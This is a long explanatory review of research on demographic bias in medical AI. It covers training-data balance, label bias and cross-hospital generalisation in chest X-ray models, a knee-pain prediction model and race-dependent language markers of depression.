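Removing 80% of the women may have had so little effect because many still remained in the training data. The researchers used one image per patient, so by a rough calculation more than 2,000 women were left. The gap for dark skin was large from the start and hardly changed, but this result is harder to interpret because the labels in Fitzpatrick 17k are unreliable and the model only had to tell tumours from other skin conditions.

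Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to treat these results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good data from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using the data to test the model rather than to train it. A developer who puts every available image of a group into the training set cannot tell how well the model works for that group.

### When the mix matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why representation matters so much in some experiments and so little in others. They trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on eleven sets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. They repeated this for one group at a time in four collections: MIMIC, HAM10000 (images of skin lesions), online comments, and handwritten digits. In MIMIC, the task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up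 of fluid around the lungs.

For each group, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results. The slope shows how much the group's balanced accuracy changes as its share rises from 0% to 100%. Slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14, a gain of 14 percentage points. The table gives some of the slopes for the medical images, first for retraining only the network's last layer and then for retraining all of it.

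| Collection | How the researchers divided the images | Slope, last layer only | Slope, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Frontal or side view | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| MIMIC | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| MIMIC | Under or over 60 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| MIMIC | Women or men | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| MIMIC | White or non-white | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| MIMIC | At random | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| HAM10000 | Source of the image | 0.020 | 0.129 |
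| HAM10000 | Women or men | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| HAM10000 | At random | −0.001 | −0.010 |

For pleural effusion, going from a training set without women to one with only women improved women's results by less than half a percentage point. The type of scanner and the angle of the X-ray mattered considerably more. Sex made a much bigger difference for skin lesions, so a finding about one disease or kind of image may not apply to another.

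Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations, none of which held consistently. The first is that extra data help most when a group was scarce in the original training data. The second is that they help most when the model was initially poor at diagnosing the group. The third is that the mix matters when positive cases are much rarer or more common in one group than in another, because changing the mix then changes how often the model sees the disease. Scarcity did not significantly predict the slopes in any of the three real collections. Poor initial accuracy significantly predicted them in MIMIC and the online comments but not in the skin images, and an imbalance of positive cases did so only in the comments.

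Alloula and colleagues offer their own explanation, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. A network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and the last layer combines these numbers into a score. According to the hypothesis, the mix of groups in the training data matters when the model gives two groups different representations even though their diagnosis is the same.

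In a simpler example, the researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell odd numbers from even ones. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and a network fine-tuned only on red digits did just as well on green ones. But a network fine-tuned only on digits below 5 did badly on higher digits, because learning to recognise a 3 does not help it recognise a 7. The colour groups and the digit groups were equally large, equally difficult at the start and equally likely to contain odd numbers, so none of the three common explanations could account for the difference.

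To measure separation in real data, the researchers compared people with the same diagnosis but from different groups. For each number in the representation, they divided its range into 50 intervals and counted the share of each group that fell into each interval. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If there were only three intervals, containing 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 30%, 30% and 40% of the other, the distance would be half of 20 + 0 + 20 percentage points, or 0.2. The researchers averaged the distances over all the numbers in the representation.

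In all three real collections, the groups with greater separation were also more sensitive to the mix. The pattern persisted when the researchers retrained the whole network or trained one from scratch, though the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. An experiment in MIMIC gives some evidence that separation causes the sensitivity. Penalising the network for separating groups reduced the separation by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy dropped from 79% to 74%, which makes the penalty a poor remedy.

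### What the theorem guarantees

Alloula and colleagues also prove a theorem about models that differ only in the mix of groups used to retrain the last layer. The earlier layers stay fixed, so each patient's representation is the same in every model. If the distance between two groups' representations is at most *ε* among patients with the same diagnosis, then switching from one model to another changes either group's accuracy by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy.

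The last layer in effect draws a boundary between representations that count as healthy and those that count as diseased. If two groups have nearly the same distribution of representations, any boundary gives them nearly the same accuracy, so each group's accuracy is within *ε* of the overall figure. This is true of both the first model and the second, so a group's accuracy can change between them by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if the distance *ε* is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 0.002, no mix could change women's accuracy by more than 4.2 percentage points.

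The theorem sets only an upper limit, so it does not show that well-separated groups will benefit from more data. That claim rests on the experiments. The theorem also does not explain why sex mattered so little for the X-rays, because it concerns the distance between whole representations, whereas the experiments measured the distance for each number separately and averaged the results. Two groups can overlap heavily on every number and still be easy to tell apart using all the numbers together.

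Gupta and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly (AUC 0.997) from the representations of Rad-DINO, a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays. The distance between men's and women's whole representations must therefore be close to 1, and at that distance the theorem doesn't rule out any outcome. The network presumably encodes many differences between men's and women's chests that have little to do with fluid around the lungs. For sex, the averaged distance is therefore a useful predictor but not a guarantee.

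Gupta and colleagues also found that how strongly a model encoded a patient's group did not predict how unequal its results were. Versions that used Rad-DINO's early layers encoded race least strongly but had the largest gaps in performance. This does not contradict the latent separation hypothesis, which concerns how much changing the training mix would alter a group's results. A group can have poor results that no such change would improve.

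Alloula and colleagues tried their method on two general-purpose models, each trained on more than a million images. They first measured the separation between groups and predicted that balancing the X-ray view or the type of procedure would help more than balancing sex or race. Balancing the view or procedure raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing sex or race had little effect.

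### Deciding whether to collect more

An older model of the problem describes more exactly what extra data can do. *Representation Matters* (2021), which calls representation fundamental to models that work for everyone, treats a model's error on a group as the sum of three parts:

error = *a* × (cases from the group)^(−*p*) + *b* × (all cases)^(−*q*) + *c*

The first part shrinks as the developers add cases from the group, the second shrinks as they add cases from any group, and the third stays the same however much data they add. If *p* is 0.5, the developers need four times as many cases from the group to halve the first part. Collecting them is worthwhile only while that part is large. When Alloula and colleagues fitted this formula to the results for men and women in MIMIC, the estimates were too unstable to use, probably because adding cases from either sex made so little difference.

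The formula also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested what happens when they do not, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added up to 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding patients from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for those of other ethnicities. Adding only patients from the group whose accuracy needed to improve was no more reliable. Neither the number of new patients nor their similarity to the hospital's own patients predicted whether accuracy would improve.

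Equal numbers are not necessarily the best target. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that many unbalanced mixes matched or beat the balanced one. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that adding synthetic X-rays significantly reduced the differences between demographic groups. Their models also relied less on misleading clues, so part of the benefit may not have come from better representation.

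Adding data from a group is most likely to help when the group is almost absent from the training set, when the disease looks different in its members, and when the new cases have reliable labels and come from the kind of clinic that will use the model. Alloula and colleagues found slopes about twice as steep as the average when a group supplied less than 10% or more than 90% of the data. Women make up far more than 10% of the public X-ray collections.

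Before collecting more data, developers can check for a gap between groups if they have enough test cases from each to measure sensitivity and specificity separately. If they find a gap, they can look for drains, cables and other clues in the images that the model handles worst, and check whether the gap remains when those clues are equally common in both groups. They can also measure the distance between the groups' representations and compare it with the distance between two random groups of the same size, because small samples exaggerate the distance. In HAM10000, where the smallest group had only 60 images, even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart.

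A more direct test is to retrain the model on the data already available, varying the group's share while keeping the total number of cases fixed. If the group's results are still improving at the largest share the developers can test, more cases will probably help. Each training run took Alloula and colleagues about an hour on one graphics processor, which costs far less than recruiting patients. Developers should retrain as much of the network as they plan to retrain in the final product. A test of the last layer alone gave a slope of 0.001 for the angle of the X-ray, which would have made the angle seem irrelevant, but the slope for the whole network was 0.034.

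Alloula and colleagues divided patients into white and non-white. They caution that a flat line for this split would not mean ethnicity is irrelevant, because a coarse category can hide differences among the people in it. They also warn that others could misuse their method to justify spending nothing on data from marginalised groups.

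## Chest X-rays: labels from hospital records and use at other hospitals

A model trained on many images of women can still miss disease in women more often than in men. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on each of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH images, and on all three combined, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. The combined set had 707,626 images, 45% of them of women.

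The researchers focused on "no finding", which means the model detected none of the diseases it looks for. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease who get this result. If a hospital used the model to decide whom doctors see first, these patients would be seen last. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider this potentially worse than mistaking one disease for another, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake.

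In MIMIC-CXR, the models underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid (American public insurance for people on low incomes) more often than others. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher underdiagnosis rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The other collections had no data on race or insurance, but the CheXpert and pooled models also underdiagnosed women and younger patients most.

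With the NIH images, the pattern by sex reversed, with the models underdiagnosing men more often than women. By age, they underdiagnosed patients over 80 most often, though the test set had very few healthy patients of that age. The researchers note that the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its doctors are studying, that a different program produced the labels, and that those labels cover a different set of diseases, so "no finding" doesn't mean quite the same thing as in the other collections. They did not establish which of these differences caused the reversal. As with pneumothorax, anatomy alone cannot explain a pattern that reverses from one hospital to another.

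### Why the errors were not just noise

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured overdiagnosis, the share of healthy patients whom the model labels as diseased. Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 sick people in one group and raises false alarms for 20 of every 100 healthy people. If its results for a second group were only noisier, both numbers would rise, perhaps to 30 each. If it tended to label members of the second group as healthy, misses would rise, perhaps to 30, and false alarms would fall, perhaps to 12.

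The researchers found that, with few exceptions, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. Random errors would not produce this pattern, so the models must have classified patients in some groups as healthy too often.

The labels may be one reason the models missed disease more often in some groups. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, software had used radiologists' reports to label each disease as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted everything except "present" as absent, so a patient whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia could enter the data as healthy. If radiologists overlook disease more often in one group, or express more doubt about it, more of that group's sick members will be labeled "no finding", and the model will learn to classify X-rays like theirs as normal. The researchers cite evidence from another part of medicine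 that doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in white ones. They warn that a model could amplify such a bias by also missing disease in patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly.

The software also makes mistakes. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist reread 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding". The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Weng and colleagues also found signs of widespread label errors in the NIH and CheXpert collections. Errors this common make any measured gap between groups less reliable, but they produce label bias only if they affect some groups more than others.

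Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Detection to Mitigation* that label noise is probably not a major cause of unequal results. They measured how often eight radiologists who read the same CheXpert images disagreed with the majority. The rate was 9.3% for images of men and 9.6% for women, 9.6% for white patients and 8.7% for Asian patients, and it differed only slightly by age. However, radiologists who all miss the same sign still agree with one another, so low disagreement doesn't rule out shared errors. The comparison also has no figure for Black patients, and it tests new readings of the images, not the labels that software extracted from old reports.

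### The objection from base rates

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that the 2021 experiment could not show what caused the gaps. The groups differed in age, in the diseases they had and in the share who were healthy. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race. Among women under 40, the share was 15% for white women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women.

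Such differences can produce the same pattern of errors without any wrong labels. A model can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray. If younger patients are more often healthy, the model will give the same faint shadow a lower disease score in a younger patient than in an older one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for all patients, so such a model would miss more sick young people and raise fewer false alarms among healthy young people.

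Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, provide some support for this explanation. Their model underdiagnosed Black patients in MIMIC-CXR more often than white patients and overdiagnosed them less often, but its AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. It ranked sick and healthy patients about equally well in both groups, and the difference in errors arose from where the threshold was set. The same did not hold for age, because the AUC was much lower for older patients.

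The remedy for a gap depends on its cause. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, developers can correct for differences in age and disease by resampling or reweighting the data or by adjusting thresholds. These methods do not work when labels are wrong more often in one group, because the same shadow is then labeled as disease in one patient and as normal in another. The most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, is to have experts relabel the images. Adding more women or Black patients with labels from the same reports would only add more of the same errors.

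The data alone are not enough to determine whether young Black women in CheXpert had "no finding" more often because they were healthier or because radiologists had overlooked more of their disease. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) argue that for any dataset, researchers can construct opposing accounts of its origins that fit equally well but call for different measures of fairness. Choosing between these accounts requires outside knowledge, such as how the hospital decides whom to X-ray.

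Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second objection, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both objections in *Nature Medicine* the same year. In their original paper, they had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable whatever each group's base rate of disease, because a sick person whom the software sends to the back of the queue is worse off even if her group has less disease. They also acknowledged that predictive parity gives a different result. Among patients whom the model cleared, women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people, because illness was less common among them to begin with.

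They were sceptical about separate thresholds. MIMIC-CXR includes two sexes, five age brackets, six racial or ethnic groups and three types of insurance, so a developer who wanted a threshold for every combination would need 180, many of them estimated from very few patients. Equalising underdiagnosis alone is easy, but it can create large differences in overdiagnosis between groups. Equalising both may be possible only by deliberately making the model worse for some groups.

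### A test set with the same mistakes

Bernhardt and colleagues' most damaging point is that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so any mistakes in the training labels would be in the test labels too.

In a hypothetical example, Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are sick, including 50 with a mild form of the disease. Doctors recognise the mild form in Group A but overlook it in Group B, so Group B's records show only 150 sick people. One model distinguishes between the groups and, like the records, counts the mild form as disease only in Group A. Another model counts both forms as disease in everyone. Each model flags 90% of the people who are sick by its own definition and 10% of the rest.

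| | Group A, either model | Group B, model that copies the records | Group B, model that treats the groups alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity according to the records | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity according to the records | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| True specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model that copies the records marks 135 of Group B's 150 recorded cases as sick, along with 85 of the 850 people recorded as healthy. Measured against the records, its error rates are equal in both groups. But it detects only five of the 50 people with the mild form. Including the 15 recorded cases it misses, it fails to detect 60 of Group B's 200 sick members, three times as many as in Group A.

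The model that treats the groups alike finds 45 of those 50 people, but the test counts all 45 as false alarms. With the 80 actual false alarms, they lower its measured specificity to 85%. A developer who insisted on equal error rates would reject this model and choose the one that misses more sick people.

If the test labels in the 2021 study contained the same bias as the training labels, a model that reproduced the bias would show no gap, and one that didn't would appear to overdiagnose the neglected group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found neither, so the gaps they measured probably came at least partly from something else, such as differences in base rates. The figures would also leave out any disease that radiologists had overlooked, so the true gaps could be larger than the measured ones. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models were fair.

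### Relabelling patients on purpose

Researchers can study label bias more cleanly by creating it themselves. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) describes such an experiment, which the 2025 primer also presents. The researchers used five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, and divided the patients into two groups by sex, age, race or skin type. In one group, they relabelled a random quarter of the positive cases in the training data as negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all twenty against the original labels.

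They expected the harm to depend on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. A model's score for an image combines what it has learned about each group:

score = (share labelled diseased in Group 0) × P(Group 0) + (share labelled diseased in Group 1) × P(Group 1)

Both shares refer to patients with similar images. P(Group 0) and P(Group 1) are the probabilities that the patient belongs to each group, given the image.

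Suppose 60% of patients with a certain borderline X-ray have the disease, whichever group they belong to. After the relabelling, only 45% of such cases in Group 1 have a "diseased" label. If the model can identify the patient's group, it gives a Group 1 patient with this X-ray a score of 0.45 and a Group 0 patient 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, only the Group 0 patient gets a diagnosis. If the model cannot tell the groups apart and they are equally common, both patients score 0.525 and get a diagnosis, because the correct labels in Group 0 raise the score for Group 1.

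This protection has limits. If 55% of patients with the same kind of X-ray had disease, relabelling would reduce the share labelled as diseased in Group 1 to about 41%. The model would then give both groups a score of 0.48 and miss these patients in both. Comparing error rates would not reveal the problem, because both groups would be equally worse off.

The results largely fit the theory. Jones and colleagues first trained separate models to identify each patient's group. The models' AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. Where it was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above that level, the relabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Men in MIMIC-CXR were an exception, because accuracy for them also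 fell significantly when the researchers relabelled women. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model had learned separate rules for the two sexes, which left fewer useful examples for each.

Sex, age and race all scored above 0.9 in both X-ray collections, so chest X-rays are the kind of image where label bias harms groups unequally. This is consistent with the wider gap Ceccon and colleagues found after giving false "healthy" labels to women in the NIH collection. Real underdiagnosis may do more harm than it did in the experiment, because doctors don't overlook patients at random. If they consistently miss one form of a disease in one group, as in the hypothetical example, the model has a clear pattern to learn. Jones and colleagues caution that their original labels, which they treated as correct, may already have contained some underdiagnosis.

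One response is to train the model not to use information about the patient's group. Jones and Glocker report that methods for doing this helped the disadvantaged group when the groups were easy to tell apart and the test labels were free of the artificial bias. When the groups were hard to tell apart, the same methods made results substantially worse for everyone. The primer also outlines a mathematical result: these methods cannot help if the test data have the same bias as the training data, because group membership then helps to predict the label. A developer who tests only on the hospital's own records may therefore mistake a useful correction for a loss of accuracy.

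Label bias gets less attention than problems with representation. In *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, representation accounts for 38% of the sources of bias reported in the literature and labels for 19%. These percentages reflect how often researchers mention each problem, so they don't show how much harm it does.

### From one hospital to another

Even if a developer has good labels and has equalised the error rates, the model may become unfair when another hospital starts to use it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six training methods to train 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax or "no finding". Standard training left large gaps, up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some of the other methods closed gaps on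 MIMIC-CXR itself without lowering the AUC much, though they often made the models' probabilities less reliable. The methods that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2022 had equalised error rates only by making results worse for every group, and none improved results for the worst-served group more than simply balancing the data.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic, the researchers checked whether the models with the smallest gaps on MIMIC-CXR also had the smallest gaps on the other images. The match was almost perfect for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs (a correlation of 0.98). But five of the 16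 correlations were negative, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

One model trained on CheXpert, for example, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often at Stanford. On MIMIC-CXR images, this underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The collections also differ in how common each label is. "No finding" applies to 10% of the CheXpert images in the study and 40% of those from MIMIC-CXR, so a threshold that works well at one hospital may work badly at the other.

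Developers rarely have data from every hospital that might use their product, so Yang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose a model using only data from its original hospital. In 42 comparisons, choosing the model whose internal representations encoded the least about patients' demographic groups worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Gupta and colleagues found no link between this encoding and unequal results in their experiments with Rad-DINO, so the method may not work for every kind of model.

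Mottez and colleagues had more success with transfer in one direction, from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. They replaced the last layer of a CheXpert model with a set of decision trees and prioritised under-represented or difficult cases for further training. This reduced gaps by sex, age and race on both datasets. However, the test covered only two American teaching hospitals, and their performance measure tends to be higher where a disease is more common, so differences in prevalence may account for some of the gaps.

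Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data. They recommend that hospitals continuously monitor the results of the models they use for each group of patients. This monitoring would catch a change like the one in the CheXpert model, but a hospital that checks a model against its own radiology reports could still overlook the patients its radiologists miss. The hospital also needs to check some cases against a more independent reference standard, such as later test results or, for symptoms such as pain, what patients report.

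### Models that learn from the reports themselves

Newer models are trained without disease labels. A vision-language model learns from X-rays paired with the radiologists' full reports to score how well a text matches an image. To test an X-ray for pneumonia, a user gives the model one sentence saying the patient has pneumonia and another saying the patient doesn't, and the model picks the better match. Training on full reports avoids the errors of label-extracting software, but the reports still contain the radiologists' judgements.

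In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested CheXzero, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR images, it underdiagnosed women, younger adults and Black patients more often than others, and Black women even more often. Compared with a conventional model of similar accuracy, CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on images from other hospitals.

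The researchers also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in a Spanish collection of X-rays that doctors had labelled by hand. The share of cases that CheXzero missed differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of the findings, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 points for 45 of them. Some of the most extreme gaps come from small samples. The largest gap by sex, 24 points, was for multiple lung nodules, which appeared in only 102 images. Adding the patient's sex, race or age to the model's text input reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

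To find out whether human experts have the same problem, Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images, using radiologists' readings as the reference standard. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions. However, the share of cases missed varied significantly more between groups for CheXzero than for the radiologists, whether patients were grouped by sex, age or race.

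Part of the explanation may be that the model can detect information about race in X-rays that radiologists cannot. In a separate test on 480 X-rays, a simple classifier using CheXzero's representations identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists guessing patients' race did barely better than chance. Radiologists who can't tell a patient's race can't apply a different standard because of it. In ordinary practice, though, they can usually look up a patient's details in the medical record, so they may be less even-handed than in this experiment.

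The comparison with radiologists also measures them against a standard set by other humans, so missing a sign that all radiologists tend to overlook would not count as an error. The 666 test images are very few for comparing small groups. If the test set has the same mix of patients as CheXpert as a whole, only about 17 images show Black women, and only the images of those who have a given disease can be used to measure how often the model or the radiologists miss it.

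## Knee pain and depression: models trained on what patients report

For some conditions, researchers can train models on labels from patients instead of doctors. No scan measures pain or low mood directly, and the person who has them is usually the best judge of how bad they are.

Two studies trained models to predict patients' own answers to questionnaires, one from knee X-rays and the other from Facebook posts. The first found signs of pain in Black patients' knees that radiologists' grades had missed. In the second, the models did poorly for Black participants even when trained only on data from Black participants.

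### The radiologist's grade

Knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down, affects 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists usually rate it on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe). A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. They look mainly for bony spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in white British populations and published it in 1957. In *The value of deep learning-based X-ray techniques*, Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2024) call the scale the gold standard for judging severity from X-rays but also "highly subjective".

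The grade is a poor guide to pain. Many people with a low grade have painful knees, and many with obvious damage feel little pain. In the United States, Black patients also report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress or social isolation, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not capture. Surgery and physiotherapy treat causes inside the knee, so doctors who think the extra pain comes from outside it may not offer them.

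Earlier research had favoured causes outside the knee, because the racial gap in pain hardly shrank when researchers compared patients with the same grade. But that reasoning holds only if the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain. There is also reason to worry about whose pain clinicians doubt. Many studies show that they disproportionately dismiss or undertreat pain in people of colour, women and poorer patients, according to Boston University's *Reducing Disparities in Pain Management Requires 'Multifaceted Approach'*.

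### Learning from reported pain

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the two explanations with data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The 4,172 participants they included had X-rays at up to five visits over four years and answered questions about how much each knee hurt during activities such as straightening it. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other patients, 97% of whom were white. Black patients had severe pain (a score of 86.1 or less) 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall.

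The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone, using 2,877 of the patients. As a secondary task, the network had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, such as bone spurs. Training minimised

(reported pain − predicted pain)² + *λ* × (sum of squared errors on the 19 features)

where *λ* sets the weight of the secondary task. So the radiologists' readings helped the network learn what to look for in a knee, but they were not part of its input, and the researchers chose the final version by how well it predicted pain.

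They then tested it on the other 1,295 patients, 16% of whom were Black. To find out how much of the racial gap each measure of severity explained, they fitted the equation

pain score = *a* + *b* × (Black or not) + *c* × severity

Here *b* is the difference in pain between Black patients and other patients whose knees look equally bad. The researchers did the same for income and education.

| Gap in pain score | Before adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the model | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the model |
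|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

Radiologists' readings explained little of the racial gap even when they used MRI, a more detailed scan. In the 22% of observations that included an MRI, their readings of it explained only 2% of the gap, while the model explained 52%.

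Black patients' knees evidently show more signs associated with pain than the grade records. But more than half of the gap remains unexplained, and could come from outside the knee or from damage that X-rays do not show. Stanford HAI, an institute at two of the researchers' university, presented the study as a definitive answer. That claim is too strong, because the model accounts for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained models on X-rays from the same initiative to predict pain and other symptoms. They start from the premise that factors both inside and outside the knee affect pain.

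Part of the 43% might instead come from the model recognising race from a knee X-ray, as some models can from a chest X-ray. It could then predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees, and adjusting for its predictions would shrink the gap artificially. Pierson and colleagues found that the model still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it outperformed the grade within every group. The model must therefore have found real signs of pain, but these results don't rule out some effect from recognising race.

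### What diversity added

In a further experiment, the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data and trained the network again. For comparison, they trained five networks on sets of the same size, made by removing randomly chosen non-Black patients instead. The grade explained 9% of the racial gap. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much (roughly 21%), and the other five averaged 4.9 times as much (roughly 44%). Removing all the poorer patients, or all those without a degree, had similar effects.

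A network trained without data from Black patients cannot have learned directly that Black patients report more pain, so the 21% is good evidence that changing the label helped by itself. The additional benefit depended on having Black patients in the training data. The experiment cannot show whether their data supplied examples of painful damage that is rarer in white patients' knees, which is the usual argument for diversifying the data, or taught the network to recognise race.

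### Who would qualify for surgery

American guidelines for knee replacement require only some visible damage on an X-ray, but in practice patients with higher severity grades are more likely to have the operation. In this study, Black patients' odds of having had knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, and their odds of taking opioids were more than twice as high.

Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which a knee qualified for surgery if it had severe pain and a grade of at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the model's prediction, setting the cut-off so that the same number of knees counted as severely diseased. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The share rose from 10% to 13% for poorer patients and from 9% to 14% for patients without a degree.

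The researchers call this analysis speculative. They did not observe surgeons' decisions, and they could not tell which features of the knee the network relied on. Knee replacement relieves pain by removing damaged tissue, so it would help the newly eligible patients only if the network had detected such damage. The grade has a similar weakness, though, because no trial had specifically shown that the benefit of surgery depends on how the X-ray looks.

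### Whether patients gain authority

Science Friday's *Can An Algorithm Explain Your Knee Pain?* introduced the model as a way to reduce frustrating appointments in which a doctor doesn't listen closely or tests turn up nothing. It could do that for patients whose pain it predicts, by giving them evidence to show a doctor who trusts images more than patients. But the model learns from patients' reports only during training. In the clinic its input is an X-ray, so what the patient says doesn't affect its output.

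Even the simulated surgery rule requires an X-ray that supports the patient's report of severe pain. At the first visit, 62% of Black patients' knees were severely painful. Of every 62 such knees, 11 would qualify for surgery using the grade and 22 using the model, which would still leave out 40. When the researchers sorted the model's predictions into five levels, each with as many knees as the corresponding grade, the levels and grades matched for only 49% of knees. Some knees would therefore move down, and some patients whose reports the grade supports would lose that support.

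The predictions are also far too imprecise to check an individual's honesty. Pain scores in the study had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so a model that accounts for 16% of the variation has a typical error of about 16.2 × √(1 − 0.16), or 14.8 points. It is therefore not unusual for a patient to report pain 15 points worse than predicted. A doctor who took the difference as a sign of exaggeration would misread the model and wrong the patient by dismissing what they know about their own pain.

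People may be more likely to make this mistake with the model than with the grade. Doctors know that the grade describes damage, which often doesn't match pain, but a "pain prediction" sounds like a measurement of pain. A hospital could guard against this by counting a high prediction in favour of a request for treatment but never counting a low one against it. Pierson and colleagues propose the model as an aid for clinicians, perhaps with a map of the parts of the knee that influenced the prediction. The rules that hospitals, surgeons and insurers adopted for using it would determine whether patients gained any say.

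### Depression in Facebook posts

Psychologists have long known that people with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and many take this as a sign of self-focus. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) examined whether this marker and others hold for both Black and White Americans. Participants shared their Facebook status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of symptoms over the previous two weeks. A score of 10 or more out of 27 usually counts as at least moderate depression, though the PHQ-9 measures severity and is not a diagnosis.

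The final sample had 868 people, 76% of them women, with equal numbers of Black and White participants matched by age and gender. The researchers used standard word lists to count first-person pronouns and negative words. They also used a program to find groups of words that tend to occur together, which they called topics.

In the sample as a whole, people with more severe depression used more "I" words and more negative language. But the use of "I" words rose with depression only among White participants. Black participants used "I" words more than White participants overall, and their use varied about as much from person to person, so a lack of variation cannot explain why it did not rise with depression.

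Results also differed by race for five of the 23 negative topics associated with depression. These five, which concerned not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, feeling like an anxious outsider, and despair, were linked to depression only among White participants. The researchers found no significant difference by race for the other 18.

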